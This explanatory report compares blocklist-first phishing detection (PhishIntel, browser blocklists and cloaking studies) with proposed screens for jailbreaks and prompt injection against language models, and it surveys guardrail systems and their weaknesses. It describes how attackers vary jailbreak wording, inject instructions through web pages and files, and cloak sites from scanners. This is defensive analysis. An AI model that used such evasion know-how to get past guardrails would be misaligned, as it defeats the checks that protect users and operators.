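# Blocklist-first screening for jailbreaks and prompt injection, and what anti-phishing experience says about it

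## What is a blocklist-first screen, and how does it work against phishing?

A blocklist-first screen is a security check that first looks up an input in stored records. These records include a blocklist of inputs already judged harmful and usually a result cache, which stores the screen's own earlier verdicts, both safe and harmful. If the input is in the records, the screen returns the stored verdict immediately. Otherwise, it sends the input to a slow classifier, which judges the content itself.

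Anti-phishing systems use this design to screen web addresses (URLs). Companies that run language models have a roughly similar problem. They receive enormous numbers of prompts, some of which are attacks, and checking each one carefully takes time and computing power. Whether the design would suit them depends a good deal on how the phishing version works and which of its parts have counterparts in prompt screening.

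### Phishing and the lists against it

Phishing is fraud by impersonation. In a typical attack, as *PHISHREV+* (Sen, Ray and Chakrabarti, 2026) describes it, someone builds a site that looks like a bank's, sends out its URL by email or text message, collects the passwords victims enter, and uses them on the bank's real site. The paper cites the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, which counted 1,069,681 attacks in the second quarter of 2026, up 10.1 percent from the previous quarter.

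Web browsers protect users from phishing mainly with blocklists. According to *PhishLang* (2024), Google Safe Browsing (the default in Chrome, Firefox and Safari) and Microsoft SmartScreen (in Edge) together reach nearly 95 percent of internet users. Two smaller lists, PhishTank and OpenPhish, appear often in research. Volunteers at PhishTank submit suspicious URLs and vote on whether they are phishing. OpenPhish runs an automated detector, vets the results, and says it publishes each new URL within five minutes of detecting it.

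These lists differ enormously in size, and their contents keep changing. *How Many Phish Can Tweet?* (Bell, 2020) tracked three of them for 75 days in 2019 and found an average of about 1.6 million URLs on Google's list, 12,433 on PhishTank and 3,861 on OpenPhish. The median URL stayed ten days on Google's list, five on OpenPhish and two on PhishTank. All three lists re-added some URLs they had removed.

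The value that a list or cache compares is called its key. A phishing list could use the URL itself as the key, but Google distributes its list as hashes. A hash is a fixed-length string computed from a text, and changing one character of the text gives a different hash. Bell's copy held mostly the first four bytes of each hash, so unrelated URLs could share a key by chance. With *k* entries and *n* possible keys, the expected number of pairs that share a key is *k*(*k* − 1)/2*n*. For 1,731,452 entries and 2³² possible keys, that is about 349, few enough to ignore for most purposes. Missed matches are a more serious weakness of exact keys. *Defending against Phishing Attacks* (2017) noted that a URL that differs even slightly from the one on Google's list produces no match.

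A false positive is a harmless input that the screen flags, and a false negative is a harmful input that it lets through. Vetted lists produce few false positives (OpenPhish calls its own "extremely rare"). Their weakness is false negatives, because a phishing page can't be listed until somebody finds it. The listing delay is the time between an attack's first use and the moment a list protects users from it. Security engineers use the term "zero-day" in several ways. Here it means any attack that no list yet contains, even if its technique is ten years old. The slow classifier is there to catch these zero-day attacks.

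### Attacks on language models, and where the screens stand

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give help it is meant to refuse. *Defending against Jailbreak through Early Exit Generation of Large Language Models* (2024) states this as an optimisation problem in which the attacker keeps the harmful question fixed somewhere in the prompt and looks for surrounding text that makes a compliant opening the most probable reply. This suggests a difficulty for blocklists, since the attacker can vary everything except the question.

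Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or its operator (the company whose product the model runs in). In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the prompt. In an indirect injection, the text is in a web page, email or file that the model reads. Indirect injection is closer to phishing than a jailbreak is in that the user is the victim, whereas the user who types a jailbreak is the attacker.

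Screens can check text at several points around a model. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection against agents (models that act through tools such as browsers and email), includes a screen that scans incoming text for six families of injection patterns before the model reads anything. *RAISED* (2026) describes a screen that runs each time a tool returns something to the agent. A small classifier from Meta called Prompt Guard 2 scores the response, and if the safety score falls below 0.5, a short notice replaces the entire response. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) screens the model's output by comparing its reply with stored examples of replies to successful jailbreaks.

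*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of components that judge content: moderation services that return a risk score, small language models fine-tuned to recognise harmful text, and large language models instructed to act as judges. Any of these could serve as the slow classifier in a blocklist-first screen, though some would be much slower than others.

### PhishIntel, step by step

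In *PhishIntel*, Li, Lock and colleagues (2024) describe a complete blocklist-first system for phishing, built at the National University of Singapore with the security firm NCS. They wanted to address a practical problem with the most precise phishing detectors, which need to see the page behind a URL, while an email contains only the URL. A crawler, the program that opens and copies the page, took up to 10 seconds in their trials, and a recent detector could take another 10 to analyze the page. Users typically expect an answer in about 2 seconds.

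PhishIntel first sends each URL to a fast worker, which checks it against a local blocklist, a copy of PhishTank's database that a background process refreshes periodically. If the URL is on the blocklist, the fast worker reports phishing. Otherwise, it checks the result cache and returns any stored verdict, which may well be "benign". If neither lookup finds the URL, the fast worker returns "pending" and adds the URL to a queue.

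When a slow worker is free, it takes a URL off the queue and checks it against one more list, Google Web Risk, a proprietary service that it has to query online. If the URL is on Google's list, the worker writes "phishing" into the cache. Otherwise the crawler opens the page, takes a screenshot and copies the HTML (the page's source code), and the detector analyses both. The detector's verdict goes into the cache whether or not it is "phishing", so the next person to submit the same URL gets an immediate answer.

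Users can also dispute a verdict. A person reviews the complaint, and the corrected entry goes into the cache. But the fast worker checks the blocklist before the cache, so if PhishTank had listed a URL by mistake, the correction would have no effect until the mistaken entry was removed from the blocklist. Li and colleagues don't discuss this problem. A real deployment would presumably need an override that is checked before the blocklist.

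They ran eight fast workers and four slow ones on a single cloud machine with one graphics processor. If every unknown URL took the full 20 seconds and each slow worker handled one at a time, the four would process 12 URLs a minute. That is very little for a company's email, so the lists and the cache have to handle most URLs for the design to work.

Li and colleagues built two applications on their system. One is a website where analysts upload a file of URLs and see the unresolved ones marked "In Queue". The other is a Microsoft Outlook plug-in with a button that readers click when they find an email suspicious, which extracts and submits every URL in the message. In both cases, the user has asked for a verdict and can leave the link alone until it arrives, so "pending" is a tolerable reply.

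### The fact that the detector relies on

The detector at the end of the queue is a reference-based phishing detector. It uses the screenshot and the HTML to identify which brand the page appears to belong to. It then compares the page's domain, the registered name that the browser contacts, with the domains that the brand uses. If the page looks like PayPal's but the domain is not one of PayPal's, the detector classifies the page as phishing.

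This works because a phisher can copy PayPal's logo, layout and wording perfectly but can't put the copy on PayPal's own domain, which PayPal controls. A more faithful copy makes the brand easier for the detector to recognise, and the domain still doesn't match. Phishers do manage to obscure the domain from human readers. One URL in Bell's data used subdomains so that it began with Facebook's web address but ended in an unrelated domain. A person skimming the link would see Facebook's address, but a program that parses the URL correctly would find the unrelated domain.

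The comparison can't detect a phishing page that imitates no brand, or one that imitates a brand for which the detector has no reference, and an attacker who broke into a company's real website would pass it. The crawler also has to receive the same page as the victim, but some sites use cloaking, showing harmless content to a security scanner and harmful content to the target. Bell guarded against a version of this problem by making the measurement software identify itself as an ordinary Safari browser, so that it would follow the redirections served to a person rather than those served to a bot.

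Still, this is an unusually good foundation for a classifier because it gives the slow step something to check that the attacker cannot fake by editing the page.

### What the evaluation measured

Li and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 random benign URLs from Tranco, a ranking of popular websites, and 1,000 random phishing URLs from OpenPhish. They found that PhishIntel's two-step design responded significantly faster on average than a plain sequential pipeline, which answers only when every component has finished. They also counted how many of the phishing reports came from blocklists and how many from the detector, and concluded that the blocklists filter out a "substantial portion" of URLs that need no further analysis.

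The speed result appears to compare the time PhishIntel takes to return any response, including "pending", with the time the sequential pipeline takes to reach a verdict. The two-step design doesn't shorten the wait for a verdict on a URL that is on no list and in no cache. The crawl and analysis take as long as before, and the URL may have to wait in a queue first. If all 1,000 benign URLs were new to the cache and each took the full 20 seconds, the four slow workers would need about 83 minutes to process them.

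The count of reports leaves out any phishing page that both the lists and the detector missed, because its denominator is the phishing that PhishIntel reported. Li and colleagues give no detection rate for unlisted attacks and no false-positive rate for the benign half of the sample. They say the system keeps its detector's strength against zero-day phishing. This is a reasonable inference, since unlisted URLs do reach the detector, but the experiment did not test it.

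The choice of phishing URLs probably also inflates the results of any system that begins with blocklists. Every URL came from a public feed, so it was already on at least one list. OpenPhish itself tells customers that its URLs will probably appear in other providers' data too, because the number of active phishing URLs is finite.

It is less clear how much this inflates PhishIntel's results, because its local blocklist is PhishTank, and Bell found little overlap between PhishTank and OpenPhish. Over the 75 days, 11,603 URLs appeared on both lists, about 12 percent of all the URLs they added and roughly 22 percent of OpenPhish's additions. OpenPhish listed over 90 percent of the shared URLs first, so even fewer of the URLs in a fresh sample from its feed would already be on PhishTank. The local blocklist may therefore have recognised only a minority of the test URLs.

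Google's list is much larger and may have recognised many more. Bell did not measure its overlap with the others because Google's entries are hashed. But PhishIntel checks Google's list only in the slow step, after the user has already received "pending". A report that the evaluation credits to a blocklist may therefore have come from the slow step, so the share of reports from blocklists doesn't measure the share of URLs that the system answers at once.

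### From URLs to prompts

Most of PhishIntel's steps have an obvious counterpart in a screen for prompts.

| PhishIntel | A prompt screen built the same way |
|---|---|
| The URL as key | A hash of the prompt, or an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) |
| Local copy of PhishTank | Stored list of known jailbreaks and injections |
| Result cache | Earlier verdicts on the same prompt, safe or harmful |
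| "Pending" reply and queue | Some rule for prompts that still await a verdict |
| Google Web Risk | An outside list of attacks, queried online |
| Crawler | None: the text is already at hand |
| Reference-based detector | A classifier that judges the text |
| Verdict written back to the cache | The same |

Each prompt would then fall into one of three groups. A known bad prompt matches the list or a harmful verdict in the cache, and the system refuses it. A known safe prompt matches a safe verdict in the cache and goes straight to the model. An unknown prompt goes to the slow classifier, whose verdict puts it in one of the other two groups the next time it appears.

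A blocklist-first screen treats unknown prompts differently from the design that large AI companies have described. According to *Exstill* (2026), which reviews accounts by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, a screen that uses little compute scores all the traffic, and a stronger one checks only what the first flags. This is a cascade, a chain of classifiers in which most inputs never reach the stages that use the most compute. A cascade passes any input that raises no suspicion, while a blocklist-first screen fully examines any input that nobody has seen before, however innocent it looks. The blocklist-first policy is stricter, and it can use a great deal of compute if most inputs are new.

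Two rows of the table show why the speed argument for a blocklist-first design is weaker for prompts than for phishing. A prompt screen needs no crawler, which accounts for up to half of PhishIntel's delay, and its analysis can also be much faster. *Exstill* quotes Meta's figures for the two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, which take 19.3 and 92.4 milliseconds to check 512 tokens (word fragments) on a data-centre graphics processor. PhishIntel's 20 seconds is more than 200 times the larger figure. Li and colleagues needed a fast step because their slow one took ten times as long as users would wait, but a prompt screen with a classifier like Prompt Guard 2 does not have that problem.

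The change in the detector's row works against the prompt screen, because a prompt has no domain. The attacker chooses every word of a jailbreak, so the prompt contains nothing unforgeable that a classifier could check the rest against. The classifier has to judge meaning and intent from the wording alone, which is harder and less certain than noticing that what looks like PayPal's login page is on someone else's server.

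A stored verdict on a URL can also become outdated, because the page can change after the detector has classified it as benign. A prompt's text is the whole input and doesn't change. But the same sentence can be harmless in one conversation and the last step of an attack in another. A cache keyed only on the latest message would return the same verdict for both. Whole conversations rarely repeat, so a cache keyed on them would rarely have a match.

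A search found no published prompt screen with all of PhishIntel's parts, though many of the parts exist separately. The clearest example is the result cache, which NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails software includes as the *Memory Model Cache*. This cache stores the verdicts of models that check prompts for jailbreaks, unsafe content and forbidden topics. It collapses repeated spaces, hashes the prompt, and looks for an exact match. If there is none, it calls the checking model and stores the verdict. NVIDIA doesn't describe a blocklist or a pending state.

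Rebuff, an early open-source prototype, kept a list of known attacks, stored as embeddings so that it could recognise similar ones. It also planted secret marker words in prompts and, when one leaked, added the offending prompt to the list. According to AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools, Rebuff's last release was in January 2024 and the project was archived in May 2025. *GuardrailAgent*, a more recent system, scores each prompt by its resemblance to the three most similar jailbreaks on file and immediately refuses close matches. It then checks the remaining prompts against documented jailbreak strategies and sends those that pass to the model.

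Many other screens also start with a lightweight, fixed check, but they mostly use rules rather than a blocklist. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes filters that look for telltale phrases and unusual command syntax. *ElephantBroker* (2026) runs six kinds of check from lightest to heaviest, starting with about 200 text patterns that take under a millisecond, and stops early on a confident detection. *Parallax* (2026) pairs 37 rules with a trained classifier and sends the classifier's uncertain detections to a further tier. Such rules can catch a prompt that nobody has seen before, but they can also catch an innocent one that contains a matching phrase. A blocklist in the strict sense catches only what is already on it, so it misses new prompts and blocks an innocent one only if that prompt was listed by mistake.

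Some jailbreak defenses also write verdicts back to memory. In *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), a judge examines each of the model's responses and adds a new rule to memory when it detects a violation. Harmless prompts add nothing, so the system accumulates knowledge only of bad inputs. *From static to adaptive* (2025) is closer to PhishIntel's loop. It keeps a memory of both attacks and benign requests, recorded as the model's internal states. It gives each new request a preliminary label based on which kind it resembles more, then simulates a response as a fuller check and stores the result. Because it matches by similarity rather than exactly, even a request unlike anything in memory gets a first label from its nearest neighbours, whereas PhishIntel would return "pending".

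## How much harm is done before a phishing blocklist catches up?

The harm caused by a blocklist's delay depends on when victims open the phishing page. A list that took a day to add a page would protect nearly everyone if most people opened the page a week after it went up, but almost nobody if most opened it within hours. The timing of visits is hard to measure because the phisher normally holds the record of who visited.

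### A year of victims, hour by hour

In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) got around this problem with the help of a financial company that phishers often imitate. Many phishing pages load images or scripts from the servers of the company they copy, and some send victims on to its real website. Either way, the victim's browser contacts the company and reveals which page it was on. The company could also recognise many of its customers because their browsers still held identifiers from earlier visits to the real site.

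From October 2018 to September 2019, the team recorded 19.4 million such events on 404,628 phishing URLs. About 4.8 million came from known customers, 3.8 million from security crawlers, and the rest from visitors the company couldn't identify. The 4.8 million are events, although the paper calls them "victims". The average victim loaded 2.43 pages, so the number of people was probably a good deal smaller.

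The average attack lasted 21 hours from first victim to last. An attack counted as detected once its URL appeared in a feed of known phishing URLs from either the company or the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG).

| Time relative to detection | What happened in the average attack |
|---|---|
| 9 h 42 min before | First visit of any kind, probably the attacker testing the page |
| 8 h 44 min before | First victim |
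| 0 | The URL appears in a feed |
| 1 h after | Browser warnings have cut the attack's success to 71.51% of its earlier level |
| 2 h after | 43.55% |
| 7 h after | Between 0 and 10%, where it stays |
| 12 h 26 min after | Last victim |

Traffic to a phishing page falls after detection for several reasons, including spam filters that stop further emails. To isolate the effect of browser warnings, Oest and colleagues looked only at customers whose accounts attackers later entered or used for fraud. They calculated what share of these customers used browsers with built-in warnings each hour and compared it with the share just before detection.

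On these figures, warnings reached full strength almost 16 hours after the first victim, in an attack that lasted 21.

Of the distinct known customers who visited a phishing page, 7.42 percent later suffered a fraudulent transaction, on average 5.19 days after the visit. That delay gives the company time to secure the account of anyone it sees arriving from a phishing page, without relying on a blocklist. It did this for tens of thousands of events during the study and then adopted the method permanently.

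### What a perfect list could have prevented

Oest and colleagues found that 37.73 percent of the victim traffic came after detection, which puts a ceiling on what faster blocking could have achieved. Call the recorded visits before detection *B* and those after it *A*. A list that acts on detection can't stop any visit in *B*. If it stops a fraction *p* of the visits in *A*, it prevents *pA*/(*A* + *B*) of the total. Even with *p* = 1, meaning that every browser in the world blocks the page the second somebody detects it, the result is only 37.73 percent. The other 62.27 percent of visits would have happened anyway. (The paper puts the earlier share at 62.73 percent, which brings the total to slightly more than 100, so one of its two figures must be a little off.)

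The 37.73 percent is the most that instant, universal blocking could have added to what the lists of 2019 already did. The total value of blocklists also includes the visits they were already stopping. When a browser shows a warning in place of a page, the page doesn't load, so the company's servers would normally have no record of the visit. The visits in *A* are therefore the ones that got past the lists. Suppose warnings also stopped *s* visits for every visit recorded. A perfect list could then prevent (0.3773 + *s*)/(1 + *s*) of all attempted visits. If warnings stopped as many visits after detection as they missed, *s* is 0.3773 and the share is about 55 percent. The value of *s* can't be determined from the study.

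The true ceiling may also have been lower, because the team identified phishing pages by matching traffic against feeds. Attacks that no feed ever found would usually be missing from the data, and a blocklist would have protected none of their victims.

The only way to raise the ceiling is to detect attacks sooner, which moves visits from *B* to *A*.

### Discovery

A blocklist fails to protect people when nobody has found the attack yet, when the finding hasn't reached their browsers, or when they ignore the warning. Discovery took nearly nine hours in the average attack. Victims' reports do little to shorten that delay. Among the phishing emails that customers forwarded to the company, the first report arrived on average 9.62 hours after a campaign began.

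In *PhishTime* (2020), Oest, Safaei and colleagues measured whether and how quickly browsers block phishing sites when there is no delay in discovering them. With PayPal's permission, they built 2,862 harmless imitations of its login page and launched them in six rounds between May 2019 and January 2020. In most of the experiments, they reported each site immediately to Google, the APWG and several other organisations. For the next week, they checked at least every 10 minutes whether desktop browsers blocked it.

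The fastest lists took about 55 minutes on average to block plain phishing sites, and Google's eventually covered 92.9 percent of them. When the researchers hid a site behind a link-shortening service, Google's list took 2 hours 58 minutes on average and covered 86.1 percent. These times start when a site was reported, so they exclude the time needed to find it. Compared with the nine hours in *Sunrise to Sunset*, they suggest that finding the attack was the slowest step.

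A phishing site could go unnoticed altogether if nobody reported it. In May 2020, Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues launched 490 test sites and reported 315 of them to Google (*Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, 2024). Desktop Chrome blocked 310 of the reported sites within a week. It blocked one of the 175 unreported sites.

Whether a site gets listed also depends on who receives the report. In *PhishTime*, 98.1 percent of sites reported only to the APWG reached Google's list, compared with 16.2 percent of those reported only to PayPal, partly because PayPal's own crawler failed during one round. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found even larger gaps between some smaller lists. Phishing.Database, for example, added domains a median of 64.4 days after the APWG did.

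Chrome tries to detect phishing without waiting for reports. Pourmohamad and colleagues examined its source code and found two small models that run on the user's device, one scoring the page's text and structure and the other its appearance. If either score passes a threshold, Chrome warns the user and sends the URL and the page's features to Google's servers, where Google decides whether to add the URL to the blocklist for everyone else.

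This is also a blocklist-first loop, in which the first visitor's browser discovers the phishing site. Browser discovery had almost no effect on the list in the 2020 and 2021 tests, but it had improved by April 2023. Among unreported test sites with a login form and no cloaking, Google listed none in the first 30 minutes, 10 percent within an hour and 51 percent within seven days. It listed none of the 70 sites that didn't show a login form.

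Pourmohamad and colleagues reported that the on-device models detected at most 14 percent of known phishing pages. In one test of 300 pages, 34 percent never received a score, in some cases because a model had failed to load or the page took longer than the 500 milliseconds that Chrome allows. A classifier can't be very thorough if it has to run on every page, on any phone, without slowing anything down.

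### Cloaking

Before a list includes a page, a person or a program has to look at it and confirm that it is phishing. Cloaked sites interfere with this step by identifying likely crawlers from their network address, location or type of device. *PhishTime* examined 183 real phishing sites that lists had been slow to block and found that at least 146 used cloaking of this kind.

The effect varies greatly with the type of cloaking. Filters that showed test sites only to phones hardly slowed Google's desktop blocklist, which still caught all of those sites. On phones, the only devices at risk, Google's list caught none of them. This was a serious gap, because mobile devices accounted for 62.73 percent of victim traffic in *Sunrise to Sunset*. Pourmohamad and colleagues found in 2023 that Google now blocked the same sites on phones and desktop computers, though at different speeds.

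Phishing sites that showed their content only after a sign of a human visitor, such as a solved CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots), evaded blocklists much better. *PhishTime* included 324 of these sites, all reported at launch. Google's blocklist caught none of them in a week, and Microsoft's caught 23, all from one group.

Cloaking also kept most phishing sites off Google's blocklist when detection started in the victim's browser. In the April 2023 test, Google listed 1 of 35 cloaked sites when visitors used Chrome's standard protection and 3 of 35 when they used the optional Enhanced mode. The browser presumably saw the phishing page, but Google's servers decide separately whether to list it. Pourmohamad and colleagues couldn't observe that step. They suspect that the servers visit the page themselves, in which case the cloaking would hide the phishing content from them.

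Google blocks far more cloaked phishing sites when reports include evidence from a person who has seen the page. *PhishTime* reported one group of cloaked sites to Google as bare URLs and another with screenshots and source code. Google blocklisted 20.4 percent of the first group and 90.7 percent of the second. Blocklisting the second group still took about 10 hours, half the length of the average attack in *Sunrise to Sunset*.

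### Distribution, and the people no warning reaches

In *Sunrise to Sunset*, browser warnings worked best seven hours after phishing sites were detected. Some of that time was spent passing information between organisations. A URL in the APWG's feed still has to reach Google or Microsoft, which then checks it before adding it to a list. Each browser then has to fetch the new entry, and the time this takes can differ between browsers that use the same list. In *PhishTime*, Firefox blocked sites an average of 10 minutes later than Chrome, probably because it stored its copy of Google's list differently.

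Some victims remained even after the seventh hour, and a faster blocklist would not help them. A user can dismiss a warning and continue to the page, and some sites avoid triggering the warning. The 0 to 10 percent that remained in the data combines these two cases, so we can't tell from it how many people ignore warnings. Other users got no warning, such as those on Samsung's browser, which carried 7.97 percent of the known customers' traffic and had no built-in phishing protection that Oest and colleagues knew of.

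### Google's move to live checks

Until Google changed the method in March 2024, Chrome's standard protection checked each address against a copy of its blocklist on the user's device, which it updated every 30 to 60 minutes. Google said that most unsafe sites now exist for less than 10 minutes, so many had appeared and disappeared between updates.

The old method of updating a browser's blocklist at fixed intervals can easily miss short-lived sites. Suppose a site exists for 10 minutes and Google lists it as soon as it goes up. A browser that updates every 30 minutes has a one-in-three chance of updating while the site exists, and one that updates every 60 minutes has a one-in-six chance.

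Chrome now asks Google's server about the address at the time of the visit. It does so in several steps:

1. Chrome looks in two caches on the device. If they show that the site is safe, it makes no request. Pourmohamad and colleagues found a similar arrangement in an earlier, optional version of the live check, with a stored list of thousands of popular sites known to be safe.
2. If the caches don't settle the matter, Chrome computes hashes of the address and keeps only a short prefix of each, which isn't enough to identify the page.
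3. Chrome encrypts the prefixes so that only Google can read them and sends them to a server run by another company, Fastly.
4. Fastly's server removes the user's network address and forwards the request. Google sees the prefixes but not who sent them, and Fastly sees who sent them but not what they are.
5. Google's server looks for unsafe addresses with the same prefixes and returns their full hashes. Chrome compares these with the full hashes of the page and shows a warning if any of them match.

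If several requests in a row fail, Chrome goes back to the list on the device for a while. It does the same if a company's network blocks Fastly's server. The old delay therefore returns whenever Chrome can't reach the new system.

The change also lets Google make the list as large as it likes, because a list on a server doesn't have to be small enough to store and update on a phone.

The live check shortens only the last step of distribution. It saves at most 30 to 60 minutes of the seven hours between detection and full protection in the 2019 data, and it does not speed up discovery. In *PhishTime*, even the fastest lists did not block any test site until about 20 minutes after it was reported. A site that existed for 10 minutes would have been gone by then, however quickly browsers received the list.

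Google says that in standard mode, its live check can protect users only from sites it has already confirmed to be unsafe. The check gives no warning about an address that nobody has judged, whereas PhishIntel would have returned "pending". Google recommends Enhanced mode to people who want more protection, because that mode also uses machine learning to judge sites that aren't on the list yet.

### What newer measurements add

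Several studies have since tested Google's protection. Their designs differ a lot, so the results are easiest to compare side by side.

| Study | Period | Sites tested | Flagged at first | Flagged within seven days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PhishTime* | 2019 | Plain test sites, reported at launch | None for about 20 minutes | 92.9% |
| Pourmohamad and colleagues | April 2023 | Uncloaked test sites with a login form, unreported | None in 30 minutes, 10% in an hour | 51% |
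| *PhishLang*, live sites | September 2023 to January 2024 | Ordinary phishing sites, reported when found | 50.9% | 84.3% |
| *PhishLang*, test sites | 2024 or later | 500 new sites, unreported, Enhanced mode | 44.2% | 67.2% |
| Kaur and colleagues | October 2026 | 4,042 new scam sites, reported when found, Enhanced mode | 16.3% | 33.0% |

The 500 test sites in *PhishLang* were brand new. No list could have contained them on the first visit, so classifiers must have caught the 44.2 percent that Chrome flagged. The model on the user's device caught only 15.4 percent when tested alone, which suggests that most of the detections came from the checks that Enhanced mode runs on Google's servers. Evasive sites escaped detection more often than ordinary ones here too. Chrome immediately flagged 56 of the 100 ordinary sites but only 29 of the 100 that disguised their text.

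This partly updates the April 2023 result, in which Google blocked nothing for half an hour, but the two tests measured slightly different things. Pourmohamad and colleagues recorded when a site reached the list that protects everybody, while the *PhishLang* test recorded whether the visiting browser gave a warning. A first visitor now has a reasonable chance of a warning in Enhanced mode, but in standard mode still depends mostly on Google having already confirmed that the site is phishing.

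The most recent figures look much worse, probably because they include scams other than ordinary phishing. *ReDence* (Kaur, Horáček and colleagues, 2026) searched newly certified domains from 1 to 28 October 2026 and confirmed 4,042 scam sites by hand. Chrome flagged 16.3 percent of them when the researchers found them. Fewer than a quarter of the sites were designed to steal passwords. The others included fake shops, false job offers and fraudulent investment platforms. Chrome flagged 44.1 percent of the password-stealing sites and 7.9 percent of the rest. The 44.1 percent figure almost exactly matches the *PhishLang* result, so Google's protection against ordinary phishing has probably not got worse. It catches much less of other kinds of fraud, where there may be no copied login page to recognise.

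Other lists caught only some of the scam sites that Google's missed. Google's list, Microsoft's list and two popular browser extensions together flagged 27.5 percent of the sites at first. All four improved over the following week, but Kaur and colleagues had reported every site to them and acknowledge that they can't say how much the reports contributed.

In *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) revisited how long phishing sites last. They took 286,237 URLs from the APWG's feed over five months and visited each one every 30 minutes until it disappeared. The median site survived 5.46 hours after entering the feed, but the average was 54 hours because a minority lasted for weeks. Sites imitating the US Postal Service had a median of only 1.76 hours.

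These numbers are a useful correction to the 21 hours in *Sunrise to Sunset*. Lee and colleagues point out that the older figure comes from attacks on a single brand, PayPal, and only from pages that loaded something from PayPal's servers. But the two studies measured different intervals. *Sunrise to Sunset* counted from the first victim to the last, while Lee and colleagues counted from a site's appearance in a feed to its disappearance.

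Neither is easy to reconcile with Google's statement that most unsafe sites last less than 10 minutes. Google doesn't say how it arrived at that figure, which covers malware as well as phishing. The APWG's feed probably leaves out many of the briefest sites, since somebody has to notice a site and report it first. A crawler that returns every half hour also can't measure a 10-minute lifespan with any precision.

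Lee and colleagues found only 18.41 percent of their URLs on Google's list. They searched the downloadable version, so the result is weak evidence of what a Chrome user gets from live checks or Enhanced mode. They also report that 83.93 percent of sites had gone before Google listed them, but they word this finding in more than one way. In one passage, they compare against Google's average listing time of 4.5 days, which a few very late entries could easily inflate. The median listing took 5.8 hours and the median listed site survived for 7.86 hours, so a typical listed site may well have been active when Google added it, though perhaps not for much longer.

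None of these newer studies counted victims, so the best estimate of the harm done before detection is still the one from 2019, which is based on a single brand and older browsers.

### Why the lists are still worth having

A blocklist can be useful because a small share of phishing attacks draws most of the traffic, so there are later visitors to protect after the first victim. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, the largest 10 percent of attacks drew 89.13 percent of the known customers' traffic, the largest 5 percent drew 77.79 percent, and 20 campaigns accounted for almost a quarter. If each phishing page had only one victim, a list would be nearly useless.

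Storing the verdict on a URL saves more computing the larger the attack is. The biggest campaign lasted 259 days and drew 145,306 known-customer events on 41 reported URLs, or about 3,500 per URL. If those were its only URLs and a careful check took 20 seconds, as it could in PhishIntel, checking each URL once would take about 14 minutes of computing, while checking the page again at every event would take more than 800 hours.

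The largest attacks were also good at evading blocklists. When Oest and colleagues reported them by hand, the attackers had often moved to a new address on the same server by the time the old one was blocked. Eight of the top 20 campaigns gave each visitor a different address, so a list of exact URLs would have been little use against them. Blocking whole domains would have solved that problem, but eight of the 20 were on domains that the attackers had broken into, so legitimate websites would have been blocked too. Listing may itself have caused some of the concentration, since lists stop some attacks before they grow large.

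Still, a phisher can't change the address in an email that has already arrived. The phisher can change where that address leads, and usually takes advantage of this. Only 3.99 percent of the emails studied by Oest and colleagues linked directly to the final phishing page. But once a blocklist includes the emailed address, it can protect everyone who hasn't clicked yet, and the study found that people continued to follow links in old messages more than a day after detection.

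## How often would a prompt already be on the list or in the cache?

A blocklist-first screen saves time only on inputs that are already in its records. The share of inputs that the list or cache can answer is the hit rate, *h*. If a lookup takes c_fast seconds and the slow classifier takes c_slow seconds, then

mean checking time = c_fast + (1 − *h*) × c_slow

because every input goes through the lookup and only the misses go on to the classifier. A local lookup takes very little time, so the second term usually decides the result.

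In PhishIntel, the system that Li and colleagues built, a full check could take 20 seconds. At a hit rate of 90%, nine users in ten get an answer immediately and the tenth waits 20 seconds, so the average wait is 2 seconds. At a hit rate of 5%, the average is 19 seconds. With a prompt classifier that takes half a second, the same hit rates give averages of 0.05 and 0.475 seconds. Raising the hit rate from 5% to 90% therefore saves an average of 17 seconds per URL but less than half a second per prompt.

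A hit rate of *h* saves a fraction *h* of the classifier's computing, however fast the classifier is. PhishIntel's four slow workers could check about 12 unknown URLs a minute, so they could keep up with 12/(1 − *h*) URLs a minute in total. That is 120 at a hit rate of 0.9 and 12.6 at 0.05.

Nearly all hits would have to come from stored safe verdicts. If 1 percent of prompts are attacks, a blocklist that recognised every one would add only one percentage point to the hit rate. The list gives more protection when attackers repeat their prompts more often, but the saving depends on how often people repeat harmless ones.

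Even a cache that never deletes anything misses each distinct input once. If *N* inputs include *D* distinct ones, the highest possible hit rate is 1 − *D*/*N*. Prompts repeat far less than URLs did in the largest phishing campaign in *Sunrise to Sunset*, which drew about 3,500 known-customer events per URL, enough to allow a hit rate above 99.9 percent.

### Ordinary chat

Most public evidence on repeated prompts comes from two collections of real conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models, gathered in 2023. *WildChat* (2024) contains another million from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their data. Researchers who use these collections usually delete duplicates first, and the number they delete is roughly the number of prompts a cache could have answered.

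*FactBench* (2024) removed 12.1 percent of 516,771 English opening prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M as duplicates. That figure seems to include some near-duplicates. Some users had sent thousands of identical prompts. The true share of duplicates may be higher, because *FactBench* had already excluded prompts shorter than 32 characters, such as greetings.

*Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) removed much more from the same collection, cutting 777,000 English conversations to 295,000. But its filter was meant to exclude automated traffic, and it dropped conversations whose opening prompts shared their first or last 25 characters. "Write a short story about" is 25 characters long, so many of the prompts it removed were probably different requests.

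*Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Schelpe, 2026) has the best direct comparison of exact and near-exact repetition. Among 13,197 WildChat prompts, 5.81 percent were exact duplicates and 31.32 percent were near-duplicates, meaning that their three-word sequences overlapped by about 90 percent or more. A sample this small understates repetition in the full log, because a repeat shows up only if both copies are in the sample. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) removed near-duplicates from all of WildChat, which reduced it from about 990,000 conversations to 520,000.

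Much of this repetition comes from software. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found one template in 81,196 WildChat conversations, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) mentions bots that send the same text with small changes to generate images or label data. A screen would have to check these prompts too, so they count towards the hit rate. But a free service attracts a lot of bots, so a company whose customers type their own questions should expect fewer repeats.

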